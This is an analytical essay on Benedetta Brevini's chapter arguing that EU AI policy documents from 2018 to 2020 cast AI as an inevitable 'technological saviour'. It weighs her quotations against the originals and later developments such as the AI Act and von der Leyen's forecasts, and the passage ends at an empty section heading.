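# Benedetta Brevini on the "technological saviour" in European AI policy

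## The chapter, the documents it reads and what it means by myth

Between 2018 and 2020, the European Union (EU) developed its first common policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in a series of declarations, strategies and expert reports. Benedetta Brevini (2021), in *Creating the Technological Saviour*, argues that these documents present AI as a saviour whose arrival nobody can stop. She holds that such talk makes the present form of capitalism look natural and keeps the ownership, control and environmental costs of AI out of democratic debate.

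Brevini is an associate professor at the University of Sydney. She works in the political economy of communication, the study of who owns, controls and profits from media and communication systems, and of how people keep or challenge that power. According to *Professor Benedetta Brevini*, her London School of Economics staff page, she was a journalist for CNBC, RAI and the *Guardian* before becoming an academic, and has written books on public service broadcasting, Amazon and AI's environmental impact.

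Brevini's text is chapter 9 (pages 145 to 159) of Pieter Verdegem's *AI for Everyone?*, a peer-reviewed, open-access collection that the University of Westminster Press published in September 2021. Verdegem complains that AI policy and AI ethics both leave out power, and Brevini's chapter is in keeping with that view. The two differ somewhat on the EU, however. In his introduction, Verdegem finds the EU's criteria for "trustworthy AI" vague, but he credits the EU with doing more than national governments to work out what kind of AI it wants.

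### The documents

The earliest text in Brevini's corpus is a declaration by national governments, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The others come from the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes its laws, and from the High-Level Expert Group, an advisory body that the Commission set up in June 2018. The group had 52 members: 23 from industry, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society.

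| Document | Date | Author | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (the Declaration) | 10 April 2018 | National governments | Political pledge |
| "Artificial Intelligence for Europe" (the 2018 Communication) | 25 April 2018 | Commission | Policy paper, not binding |
| Coordinated Plan on AI | 7 December 2018 | Commission | Policy paper, not binding |
| Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | 8 April 2019 | High-Level Expert Group | Advice, voluntary |
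| Policy and Investment Recommendations | June 2019 | High-Level Expert Group | Advice to the Commission |
| White Paper on AI | 19 February 2020 | Commission | Consultation paper ahead of legislation |

None of the six documents placed a legal duty on anyone. In the Declaration, the governments agreed to "exchange views", to "consider" funding and to keep talking to the Commission. HIIG's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (2018), a commentary from a Berlin institute for internet research, described the Declaration as an "informal agreement".

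Brevini makes some small errors about the Declaration. She writes that the Commission presented it and that "all 28 Member States including Norway" had signed. All 28 member states did sign, but Norway, which is not in the EU, was an additional signatory. The European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists 24 member states and Norway as signing on 10 April, followed by Romania, Greece and Cyprus in May and Croatia in July. More importantly, when Brevini quotes the governments' promise of a common approach "to increase the EU's competitiveness, attractiveness and excellence" in AI research and development, she drops those quoted words without marking the gap. The omission hurts her own case, since the missing words make the economic motive explicit.

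Brevini last consulted her online sources on 1 May 2020. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's binding regulation on AI, in April 2021, five months before the book came out, so the chapter covers the years when EU policy on AI still consisted mostly of statements rather than binding rules. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) follow a closely related question through to 2025 in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*.

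Brevini says little about her method. She describes a research agenda that joins political economy to cultural analysis and treats the making of myths as an essential part of the inquiry. She gives no rule for choosing passages and no coding scheme, meaning a fixed set of categories into which a researcher sorts every passage. She calls the myths "recurrent" and "omnipresent", which are claims about frequency, but she does not count anything. Her evidence for the myths comes from four of the six documents; she describes the Declaration and the Policy and Investment Recommendations but quotes neither in support of a myth. Her quotations show that the EU used such language, but a reader has to consult the originals to find out how typical it was and what surrounded it.

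### Myth and its neighbours

Brevini takes her idea of myth from the French critic Roland Barthes and from Vincent Mosco, the Canadian political economist whose book *The Digital Sublime* (2004) is her main model. Barthes defined myth as "depoliticized speech", a phrase Mosco adopts in *From the myth of cyberspace to the political economy of computer communication* (2005). Mosco had explained in his book that myths depoliticize because they "purify social relations by eliminating the tensions and conflicts" of political life. Wegenstein quotes this line in a review of the book, also titled *The Digital Sublime*. A myth in this sense is a story that makes a contested political arrangement look natural, so that people who live by it stop noticing that somebody chose the arrangement and somebody else lost by it.

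The terms "common sense" and "hegemony" come from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. Common sense means the everyday beliefs that a society takes for granted at a given time. Hegemony is rule by consent, in which a dominant group's outlook becomes the default for everyone. Brevini at one point equates myth with common sense, but keeping them apart is clearer because a story can circulate for years without anybody taking it for granted.

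The remaining two terms, technological determinism and solutionism, concern beliefs about technology. The British cultural theorist Raymond Williams defined technological determinism as the view that a new technology "emerges" from technical study and experiment and then changes society. He rejected this view, arguing that technology is "always in a full sense social" because social relations shape both its development and its use. Solutionism, a term the writer Evgeny Morozov popularised in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), means recasting complex social questions as problems with "definite, computable solutions".

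Suppose a hospital board tells its doctors they must adopt an AI system for reading scans. If the chair's reason is that AI is coming to radiology whatever anyone decides, the chair is a technological determinist. If the board treats an eight-month waiting list only as a problem of slow scan reading, and overlooks the vacant nursing posts and the scanner that keeps breaking down, that is solutionism. The myth is the wider story that every modern hospital moves on to AI as it once moved on to X-rays, so nobody thinks to ask which company will own the scans or who answers for a missed tumour. If a new doctor ten years later finds it odd that anyone ever read a scan unaided, the belief has become common sense. If the nurses' union by then also judges a hospital by its AI, although its members would have gained more from new posts, that is hegemony. A ministry that ordered the purchase would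 instead be using coercion and would not need the myth.

Determinism and solutionism are separate beliefs, and a person can hold either without the other. A radiologist who expects AI to arrive unstoppably and wreck the profession is a determinist but doesn't see AI as a solution. A manager who thinks AI will clear the waiting list, but only if the board has the courage to buy it, is a solutionist who doesn't think AI is inevitable. Brevini conflates the two beliefs when she calls solutionism "the only logical consequence of late capitalism". An official's promise that AI will solve something is not by itself evidence that the official thinks AI is inevitable.

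Brevini describes three ways people use myths to defend the status quo. The first is to control political debate, as when a hospital's chair lets the board discuss how fast to buy an AI system but not whether to buy one. The second is to take the politics out of a question, as when the board treats the ownership of patients' scans as a technical detail and leaves it to the IT department. The third is to sustain hegemony, so that a doctor who would rather hire nurses sounds like an enemy of progress.

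These uses call for different evidence. Showing that somebody controlled a debate would require agendas, drafts and the names of people who did not take part. The wording of a document may be enough to show that its writers depoliticised a question. Hegemony concerns what people believe, and policy papers are poor evidence of that. Brevini works mainly from policy papers, so her evidence is strongest for depoliticisation.

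The strength of her claim also varies. When she lists the uses of myth, she says it makes a rival way of talking "difficult". In her introduction, alternatives become "virtually impossible" to conceive, and in her conclusion they become "impossible". Only the mildest version allows for a chapter like hers. It is also the only one that agrees with Gramsci, who describes common sense in the passage she quotes as "continually transforming itself".

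### Why a myth can be true

Mosco writes that myths "are neither true nor false, but living or dead", a formula he borrows from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. IFTF's *The Digital Sublime*, a review of Mosco's book from the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California, quotes the line from page 29. A myth in this sense is alive as long as people use it to understand their situation and decide what to do, whereas in everyday English a myth is a false belief. Two years before the book, Mosco (2002), in *From Here to Banality*, was a little more cautious, treating myths "not just as false statements but as living transcendent stories" that help people cope with life's contradictions. The philosopher Chiara Bottici similarly suggests in *Myth* that political myth is foremost "an act of doing" and only secondarily a way of saying something.

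One of Mosco's examples is the telegraph. At a banquet in New York in December 1868, the toastmaster declared that Samuel Morse's invention had "annihilated both space and time in the transmission of intelligence". This was close to the truth for messages. Other admirers expected the telegraph to end war, which it did not. Both ideas belonged to the same story, and the one that was largely true presumably made the other easier to believe.

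The same goes for the hospital. Its AI may well read scans better than any radiologist, but the board's story would still be a myth if it hid the decision about who owns the scans. So AI's test results neither refute nor support Brevini's argument. A policy paper that openly discussed who should own and control AI, or whether to do without it in some area, would count against her.

She does not keep to this definition throughout. She supports her case with a 2018 article by M. C. Elish and danah boyd, who found that business rhetoric about AI went "far past the current methodological capabilities". This complaint about exaggeration depends on what the methods of 2018 could do, and it has become less convincing as the systems have improved. Those improvements do not weaken the argument about ownership and control, which never depended on AI failing.

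Mosco wrote in 2005 that myths reveal things as well as conceal them, and he gave the desire for identity and community as an example of what they reveal. Brevini hardly uses this part of his idea. The Commission's promises that AI will help to treat chronic disease and reduce road deaths are also clues to what officials think Europeans want.

The reviewer at IFTF objected instead that Mosco had studied famous authors and public intellectuals, whereas the people who bring a myth of cyberspace to life are the millions who use it to make sense of going online. The same objection applies to Brevini, who studies official authors and infers from them what has become common sense.

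### The information revolution

Brevini offers as a precedent the "information revolution", the belief that computers and networks were bringing about a new kind of society. Following Nick Dyer-Witheford's *Cyber-Marx* (1999), she dates its rise as a dogma of government and corporate planning to the late 1970s. Growth had faltered in that decade, and political and business elites backed information technology and neoliberalism (free markets, privatisation and a smaller role for the state) together as remedies. The belief suited the governments of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan better than it suited the Keynesian state before them, which had managed the economy through public spending.

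In the 1990s Bill Clinton's administration took up the idea. According to Brevini, Congress launched the "information superhighway" by passing a National Information Infrastructure Bill in 1994, and Vice-President Al Gore championed it in speeches around the world. She cites Francis Fukuyama for the philosophy of the period. She reads *The End of History* (1992) as claiming that the end of the Cold War had left no reasonable alternative to neoliberalism. Mosco's summary of the same book names liberal democracy, which is different from neoliberalism, as Fukuyama's end point. In *The Great Disruption* (1999), Fukuyama added that a society built around information tends to produce more freedom and equality, and that hierarchies of all sorts had begun to crumble.

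Mosco has better evidence linking the story to the policy. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, the founding director of the MIT Media Lab, published an open letter in *Wired* to Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House of Representatives. He hailed a revolution from "a world of atoms to one of bits" and then asked for cooperation to "help (read: force) other nations to deregulate and privatize their telecommunications". The highway metaphor was already in use in 1972, when *The Wired Nation*, a book on cable television, urged the United States to build an "electronic highway system". Mosco calls forgetting such precedents "historical amnesia", in a passage Brevini quotes.

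The precedent supports her on one point, that a hopeful story about technology can help promote a disputed economic programme, but it doesn't settle whether the EU's papers did the same. Negroponte explicitly asked for privatisation, while the Commission paired its strategy with public money, a 70 per cent rise in annual research spending on AI that was to bring the total for 2018 to 2020 to €1.5 billion. Some of the 1990s forecasts also turned out to be right. Most American households now pay for high-speed internet, although in 2002 Mosco scorned the slogan "if you build it, they will come", citing a US government report that almost every American family could get a connection but many saw no compelling reason to pay for one.

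## The three myths and the passages offered as evidence

Brevini finds three myths in the EU's documents: that AI solves the biggest problems of humanity and capitalism, that nobody can stop it, and that it surpasses human intelligence. Together they portray AI as a "technological saviour". Her evidence in Verdegem's collection is about a dozen short quotations, several of which read differently in context.

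### AI as the solution to the biggest challenges

For the first myth, Brevini relies mainly on the opening page of the European Commission's 2018 Communication, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. There the Commission wrote, "AI is helping us to solve some of the world's biggest challenges", and named chronic disease, road deaths, climate change and cyberattacks. Brevini quotes the sentence twice, once correctly and once as "AI will help us to solve". The slip matters because it turns a claim about the present, which readers could check in 2018, into a prediction.

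The Commission gave medical examples that readers could check. Danish emergency services were using AI to recognise cardiac arrest from the sound of a caller's voice. Austrian radiologists were using it to detect tumours more accurately by comparing X-rays with a large amount of other medical data. Each tool does one task within somebody's job, so "helping" is a fair word for it. The Commission gave no such example for climate change in that introduction.

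The Communication also included warnings alongside its promises. One page later, officials wrote that some jobs would disappear and most would change, and that some applications might make biased decisions. Further on, they warned that AI could hit lower-skilled jobs hardest and widen the gaps between people, regions and industries unless governments acted early. Brevini quotes none of these warnings. They make the Communication a more ordinary policy paper than her account suggests, with large promises and concerns about side effects.

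Brevini reads the Commission's comparison of AI with the steam engine and electricity as another sign of the myth. The comparison places AI among inventions that people now take for granted, and few readers would ask whether Europe should have refused electricity. But steam also brought coal smoke and child labour in the mills, so comparing AI to it suggests upheaval more than rescue. Later in the paper, the Commission mentioned electricity again to introduce its discussion of jobs, and said that such technologies had raised concerns as well as bringing benefits.

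Her third passage comes from the High-Level Expert Group, which called AI "a promising means to increase human flourishing". Brevini takes this to mean "solving all problems of society". The group wrote only that AI "has the potential" to transform society, that it "can help to facilitate" the United Nations' development goals, and that it is "not an end in itself". But one of the group's examples, that AI systems can promote gender balance, does support her. The number of women who reach senior posts depends on who does the hiring, who looks after the children and what the law requires, so treating gender balance as a task for AI systems comes close to solutionism.

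Brevini could have found better evidence in two documents from December 2018. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) summarised the Commission's April strategy, but changed "treating chronic diseases" to "curing diseases" and dropped "some of" from "some of the world's biggest challenges". Its annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), kept "some of" but listed benefits from new therapies to better weather forecasts and added, "The list is virtually endless." That is much closer to describing a saviour than anything she quotes under this heading.

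None of the passages Brevini quotes mentions capitalism. She adds that part of the myth herself, by reasoning that capitalism caused the problems AI is supposed to fix. This is plausible for some of them but strained for others, since people would have chronic diseases under any economic system. Her argument would be stronger if she looked at the causes the Commission left out. A footnote to the promise on road deaths that she quotes attributes about 90 per cent of accidents to human error. If drivers are the problem, self-driving cars are the obvious answer, and speed limits, street design and bus services drop out of the discussion, which is what Brevini means by depoliticisation.

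### AI as inevitable

Brevini calls the second myth "ineluctability" and argues that the EU built it "through a constant emphasis on its urgency". She quotes the 2018 Communication's line that European industry "cannot miss the train". She also quotes the European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which called it essential that hospitals, transport services and other public bodies "rapidly begin to deploy products and services that rely on AI".

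Urgency is different from inevitability. An inevitable event will happen whatever people do, but someone who calls for urgent action means that what people do now will change the result.

In context, most of Brevini's quotations are about urgency. The line about the train comes from a passage on European firms' slow adoption of digital technology. In 2017, only a quarter of large companies and a tenth of small and medium-sized ones used big data analytics. The Commission was afraid that they would miss the train, which implies that adoption was not inevitable. Brevini also quotes the phrase "better prepare our society for AI" and interprets it as expecting a "divine advent". The phrase is part of a heading about education, and the text below it deals with retraining and with more than 600,000 vacancies for digital experts.

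The urgency can also be traced to the European Council, where the heads of the national governments meet. In October 2017 it said that the EU needed "a sense of urgency" about trends such as AI, and it also asked for high standards of data protection and digital rights. The European Commission went further and denied that AI was inevitable, in a sentence Brevini doesn't mention: "Like any other technology, AI is not just imposed on society." It gave governments, employers, unions and civil society the job of steering AI.

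Brevini has a good reply available, though. The Commission left open who would lead in AI but treated its adoption by Europeans as certain, much as a coastguard who tells a village to evacuate treats leaving as a choice and the storm as a certainty. It wrote that the "vast majority" of European companies, large or small, "should also adopt AI technologies", and that if Europe failed to invest, it risked "being a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere". Even in the bad outcome, then, Europeans use AI that they buy from others. The train image also fits this reading, since passengers decide whether to board but not where the line goes. The steering that the Commission had in mind mostly meant sharing the benefits and training people, and the paragraph describing it opens with what it would take for them "to accept AI".

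The White Paper is mixed evidence for Brevini's argument. In that passage, the European Commission's only reason for calling rapid deployment essential was that the technology was mature enough in healthcare and transport. It then discussed possible harms at length, including loss of life, mass surveillance and facial analysis programs that often got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong. It also reported that Germany's Data Ethics Commission wanted five levels of regulation, with a complete ban on the most dangerous systems. The European Commission therefore knew by February 2020 that Europe could do without some kinds of AI, which counts against Brevini. But it mentioned the German proposal as one of several national schemes that might fragment the European market, and it defended regulation partly because trust would "speed up the uptake of the technology". It acknowledged that particular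 uses of AI could be refused, but did not discuss the possibility of Europe using little AI overall.

Governments elsewhere sent the same double message. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) read 14 strategy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, nearly all published between 2017 and 2020. They first collected themes without regard to country, then worked out how the themes formed a story. All four governments told nearly the same story: AI is a historic upheaval that no country can avoid, rivals are racing ahead, the consequences are uncertain, and so national leaders must take charge. Bareis and Katzenbach call the appeal to leadership "somewhat inconsistent" with the earlier claims, because leaders can do little about a force that nobody can resist. Emmanuel Macron made both claims in one speech, saying that the AI revolution "is happening today"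 and that "we have to choose".

The countries wanted AI for different purposes. Germany stressed manufacturing and ethics, France a humanist mission, the Trump administration free markets and American greatness, and China social order and monitoring. The comparison supports Brevini's argument by showing that officials well beyond Brussels treated the adoption of AI as settled. However, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bareis and Katzenbach also draw on Barthes and Mosco and were looking for myths. The comparison also complicates her argument, because it shows that a Communist Party can tell the story as readily as a free-market government, so the myth of inevitability does not belong to neoliberalism alone.

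Bareis and Katzenbach add a mechanism missing from Brevini's chapter. A government announces a future and funds it. Companies, universities and ministries then organise themselves around the money, and the politicians who made the promise have to deliver. After some years, reversing course becomes harder than continuing. The 2018 Communication set a target of at least €20 billion in public and private investment in AI by the end of 2020. Spending on that scale can make a forecast come true, so a choice made in 2018 may be very hard to undo now. Officials' claims of inevitability are therefore false at first but become truer as others act on them.

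Urgency can also shrink a democratic choice without denying that the choice exists, as Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat concluded in *Creating certainty where there is none* (2025). They studied 31 English-language texts by prominent commentators on technology, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They attributed 13 to enthusiasts and 10 to "catastrophists", who fear disaster, and classed 5 as critical of both camps and 3 as presenting several views. They compared the texts' claims with technical research, then examined the political implications of those claims under four headings: how the writers compared humans with machines, how much agency they gave to AI, what they assumed about markets, and how they described time.

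The enthusiasts and the catastrophists both described a single future that was arriving fast, and both wanted immediate action. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that this favours whoever is ready to act, usually the technology companies, over parliaments and citizens, who need time to deliberate. A hospital board that must decide on an AI system by Friday can still vote, but it won't have time to consult the nurses. The sample is small, was chosen for prominence, and covers commentators rather than EU officials. Still, the argument lets Brevini keep most of her conclusion, because her quotations show urgency much better than inevitability, and urgency may be enough to keep alternatives off the agenda.

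### AI as superior to human intelligence

The third myth has the thinnest support in the documents. Brevini's main evidence is a sentence from December 2018, in which the European Commission wrote that trained algorithms can correctly sort objects they haven't seen before, and do so more accurately than people "in more and more cases". In April it had written "in some cases". Both versions are about sorting, such as telling pictures of planes from other pictures. Doing such a task better than people doesn't amount to surpassing human intelligence, just as a pocket calculator doesn't surpass it by being better at long division. The sentence also served a narrower purpose, since it comes from a section on data and the Commission went straight on to conclude that companies developing AI in Europe needed better access to data.

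Brevini also argues that the Commission expected AI to transform our world, our society and our work, "thus implying that its abilities will exceed human cognitive functions". The conclusion doesn't follow, because the steam engine, to which the Commission itself compared AI, transformed all three and had no cognitive functions. The 2018 Communication even advised Europeans to learn skills that "cannot be replaced by any machine", such as critical thinking, creativity and management, though that assurance has held up less well than the sentence about classification.

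Better evidence for the third myth came after Brevini had finished, in speeches by the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. She was cautious at first, telling a summit in November 2023 that she did not know how close machines that can reason were (von der Leyen, 2023, *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety*). In Paris in February 2025, she said that "some expect" models approaching human reasoning within a year (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). Three months later, she used "we" instead of "some". She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

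Von der Leyen used the forecast to illustrate an argument about public money in a speech that was not about AI, according to the text republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York. Ninety per cent of the EU's long-term budget is allocated from the start, and she wanted more of it to stay flexible because nobody could know what the EU would face next.

On 10 November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter asking her to withdraw the statement. Seventy-three scientists had signed it, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) reported more than 200 signatories in *AI hype is steering EU policy off course*. The signatories said that the Commission had disclosed its sources only after a lengthy process, and that the sources were statements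 by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. In the letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reprints, they called these "marketing statements". According to The National (2025), they also argued that relying on technology executives could weaken the Commission's ability to regulate their companies.

The Commission played down the forecast but did not withdraw it. A spokesperson quoted in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* denied that the Commission was predicting human-level AI for the following year and said only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. "Approach human reasoning" is a weaker phrase than "human-level", but the words "we expect" still made the statement a prediction, and it included a date.

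The prediction was for 2026, and it has held up well, at least in mathematics. In July 2025, two months after the speech, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, which was enough for a gold-medal score. Most of the human contestants did worse, so "approach" looks like an understatement for competition mathematics. But Olympiad problems are chosen in advance by setters who already know a solution, and human reasoning also includes deciding which problems are worth working on.

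The Olympiad results make part of the study of technology commentators out of date. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues supported their doubts about machine reasoning mostly with results from the time of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, such as errors in arithmetic and trouble with problems unlike any already solved. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so models that solve five out of six have overcome at least some of those limits.

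Even if von der Leyen was right, that does not answer the scientists' complaint about her sources. Amodei, Huang and Altman run companies that sell AI models or the chips for them, and a regulator that takes its forecasts from the firms it regulates has a problem even when the forecasts come true. The forecast also did not settle what to do with the budget. A politician who accepted it could have asked for a flexible reserve, as von der Leyen did, or for a fixed sum to retrain workers, or for publicly owned computing centres. The forecast made her choice sound like common prudence. Brevini's idea of myth covers this political use of a forecast, even a true one, because it does not require a myth to be false.

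Garibay-Petersen and colleagues make a related point about responsibility that does not depend on the technical results they cite. There are usually ways to hold an official or a doctor to account for a bad decision, but when an organisation hands the decision to an AI system, it may be unclear who answers for a mistake. Making the system more accurate reduces the number of mistakes but does not clarify who is responsible for them.

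## The argument that these myths protect corporate power

Brevini's larger claim is about who gains from the three myths. She argues that they protect the companies that already dominate AI, because they keep awkward questions off the political agenda. The argument runs through several pages of Verdegem's collection and has five steps:

1. The myths dominate the EU's documents on AI.
2. As a result, people find alternatives hard to think of, and debate leaves out who owns AI, who controls it and whether it serves the public interest.
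3. Leaving out those questions benefits the firms that already lead the market.
4. The same firms feed the myths by lobbying and by paying for research.
5. Decisions about the direction of AI therefore move from governments to company boardrooms, which Brevini calls "the privatisation of public policy".

Brevini's quotations only partly support the first step, since they show urgency better than inevitability. The later steps also have a gap, because a story can benefit technology firms without those firms having spread it. Officials have their own reasons to hope that AI will cure diseases and raise growth, so she needs evidence that the firms influenced them as well as evidence that the firms benefit. Lobbying can also work without any myth, since a company can get a clause deleted from a draft law whatever the public believes.

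Brevini also leaves unclear what the myths are supposed to legitimate. The chapter's subtitle includes "Super Capitalism", a phrase she never defines or uses again. In the text she uses "neoliberal ideology", "late capitalism" and "current capitalism" interchangeably. If she means neoliberalism, an EU that plans public investment and writes rules for companies is a poor example of it. If she means capitalism in general, her claim is true but uninformative, since EU papers on steel or dairy farming take private ownership for granted too. Her argument is most interesting as a claim that EU policy leaves ownership and control of AI with a few large firms and treats this concentration as nobody's decision.

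### The evidence of industry influence

Brevini shows that industry took part in EU policy through two advisory bodies. In the High-Level Expert Group, industry was the largest bloc with 23 of the 52 seats, more than twice as many as civil society but four short of a majority. Brevini draws no conclusion from these figures. They show the group's membership, but finding out whose views prevailed would require comparing successive drafts. The other body, the European AI Alliance, is an online forum where companies, trade unions, consumer groups and anyone else could comment on the policy.

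Most of her evidence concerns universities. She reports that Google spent millions of pounds in five years on research at British universities, including the Oxford Internet Institute, and that DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, supported studies on the ethics of AI. Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for AI ethics research. Amazon co-funded a programme on fairness in AI with the US government's National Science Foundation.

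These firms were funding research on the standards by which people would judge them, which is a good reason to read that research carefully. But the cases don't show that the firms influenced EU drafting. Brevini doesn't name any funded study that reached a Commission official, or any Expert Group member who received funding. Her statement that technology giants are "determining policy outcomes" rests on a one-page article in *Nature* by the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, which is also her source for the American programme.

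Brevini could have found more direct evidence in the footnotes of the European Commission's 2018 Communication, which she quotes. The Commission based its economic case on work by consultancies that advise companies on adopting AI. On the opening page, it cites Accenture's *Why AI is the future of growth* and a 2013 McKinsey forecast that automated knowledge work, robots and self-driving vehicles could be worth €6.5 trillion to €12 trillion a year by 2025. That sum includes "higher quality of life in ageing populations", which makes it almost impossible to check.

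Brevini also cites, as an example of urgency, the Commission's remark that Europe was behind in private investment in AI. The figures for that remark came from McKinsey too. They put private investment in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America.

The Commission thus used McKinsey's estimates as a reason to hurry. This supports Brevini's suspicion that business supplied the story, but it doesn't point to the American platforms she has in mind, because McKinsey can earn fees when a German car maker adopts AI, whoever owns the model. The Commission also used sources with other interests. It took its warning about lower-skilled jobs from the OECD, and its examples of ethical principles included a list from UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions. Von der Leyen's later forecast about human reasoning is more direct evidence for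 Brevini's suspicion, because the Commission relied on technology executives for it.

### Ethics in place of politics

Brevini acknowledges that EU officials discuss bias and discrimination, but she objects that they treat these only as matters of ethics, which in her view hardly addresses the deeper inequalities behind the technology. Others make a harsher charge of "ethics washing", adopting ethical principles in order to look responsible and delay binding law. Oleart and Flores Moleón, citing a 2022 article by Carlsson and Rönnblom, report that critics made this charge against the Expert Group's guidelines and called them "watered down" by compromises with industry.

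The guidelines support Brevini's argument about ownership. The group based them on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning people can find out how a system reached its result. A hospital could satisfy all four even if a single company owned every medical scan in the country. The group also presented ethics partly as a selling point, which it called "responsible competitiveness".

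If the guidelines were meant to avoid regulation, however, they failed. The EU passed the AI Act, and its preamble refers to them by name. In a passage Brevini doesn't mention, the European Commission wrote in April 2018, before the group existed, that self-regulation could provide only "a first set of benchmarks" and that public authorities had to make sure the law protected fundamental rights.

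Even Oleart and Flores Moleón, severe critics of EU policy, prefer the guidelines to the later laws and codes. The group asked for safeguards against surveillance and manipulation, gave citizens a role alongside companies and regulators, and warned that no code could replace ethical reasoning. A company can accept a demanding guideline more easily than a demanding law, because the guideline is voluntary. But the group at least treated ethics as open to debate, and its industry members did not keep that view out of the text.

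### The AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, seems to refute Brevini's whole argument. It bans some uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and places binding duties on high-risk uses and on general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots. Nobody could have written such a law if the myths had made alternatives "impossible" to think of.

It does refute the strongest wording of her claim. The milder version still holds, because a law can restrict what companies do with AI without addressing who owns it. Oleart and Flores Moleón argue that this happened. They asked what "sociotechnical imaginary" the EU had based its policy on, meaning a shared vision of the future people want from technology and the risks they want to avoid. They compared the Expert Group's 2019 guidelines, the AI Act, and the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary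 code for companies that supply general-purpose models.

They coded each document on eight dimensions: the future it presents as desirable, geopolitics, the values that justify action, the actors responsible, whether AI is a problem or a solution, the policy areas involved, the risks, and the function AI is meant to perform. They also tied each finding to an identifiable passage, which makes their reading easier to check than Brevini's. However, they report no counts and no test of whether a second reader would code the passages the same way.

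| | Ethics guidelines (2019) | AI Act (2024) | Code of Practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding | Voluntary |
| Desired future | Europe leads in advanced and ethical technology | AI as a tool for human well-being | Companies release models only when the risk is acceptable |
| Who is responsible | Developers, executives, regulators and citizens | Suppliers and users of AI systems, and individuals through "AI literacy" | The companies that sign, under EU supervision |
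| Problem or solution | Both | Useful almost everywhere, with some risks | A risk that companies can manage by monitoring |

Oleart and Flores Moleón's main finding concerns responsibility. The AI Act places most duties on "providers and deployers", the organisations that supply and use AI systems. It never names the large technology firms and singles out only small and medium-sized companies, as possible beneficiaries. Under the Code, a company that signs must write its own safety framework, define its own "systemic risk acceptance criteria", put executives in charge of risk and report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. They conclude that large technology firms now help to produce the regulation that is supposed to restrain them. They see this as a gradual development from the guidelines rather than a break with them.

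In the hospital, this would be like asking the supplier of the scan-reading system to decide how many missed tumours are acceptable, while an inspector checks the paperwork. That is closer to the "privatisation of public policy" than anything in Brevini's chapter. Still, sharing responsibility with companies is normal in regulation. Car makers test their own brakes, and the people who built a model are often best placed to test it. But the inspector needs to be able to reject the supplier's figure, and to do so when it is too high.

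The wording of a code cannot settle that, and there is little enforcement to study yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, enforcement of most of the Act began only in August 2026. The Commission recommends the Code as a practical way to comply, according to the same briefing, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following an official EU technical standard does.

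Oleart and Flores Moleón go further than their evidence when they call the EU's phrase "human-centric" AI "political bullshit", which they define as talk meant to deceive the public. They coded texts, and texts alone rarely show an intention to deceive. They have better evidence for their point that "human" is undefined in the phrase and could mean the owners of AI companies or the low-paid workers who label the data.

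### Catching up with the American firms

Another objection is that the EU wants to compete with large American technology companies rather than serve them. In 2018 the Commission described buying AI "developed elsewhere" as the bad outcome, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to help Google or Amazon.

Brevini's best answer is that this contest is about which companies win. European governments can spend public money to build up European firms without asking whether the public should own any of what it pays for. In the meantime, a policy of rapid adoption sends customers to companies that already have products to sell, and Oleart and Flores Moleón note that the leading AI suppliers in the EU are still American-owned. But this answer changes her argument, because the beneficiaries become private AI companies in general, including European ones that have yet to grow, rather than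 just "the most powerful technology giants".

The Commission's 2025 AI Continent Action Plan fits the revised version well. In it, the Commission described an "AI race" in which Europe risked falling behind the United States and China, and expected the next generation of models to be a step "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The Green European Journal, which restates Brevini's three myths almost exactly under the name "AI futurism", objects that the plan puts competitiveness first and no longer mentions safeguards. That is an exaggeration, since the Commission also promised a service desk to help companies comply with the AI Act, but such help does not amount to a debate about control.

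The plan is not binding, and the Cloud and AI Development Act, through which the EU wants to triple the number of data centres and invest in AI "gigafactories", was still a proposal in August 2026. The Commission has made the Act part of a package on "technological sovereignty". This complicates Brevini's claim that EU policy leaves out ownership, because officials in Brussels now discuss ownership a great deal. They mostly ask whether the owner is European, and much less often whether it should be a public body or a cooperative.

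### Critics, and what would count against hegemony

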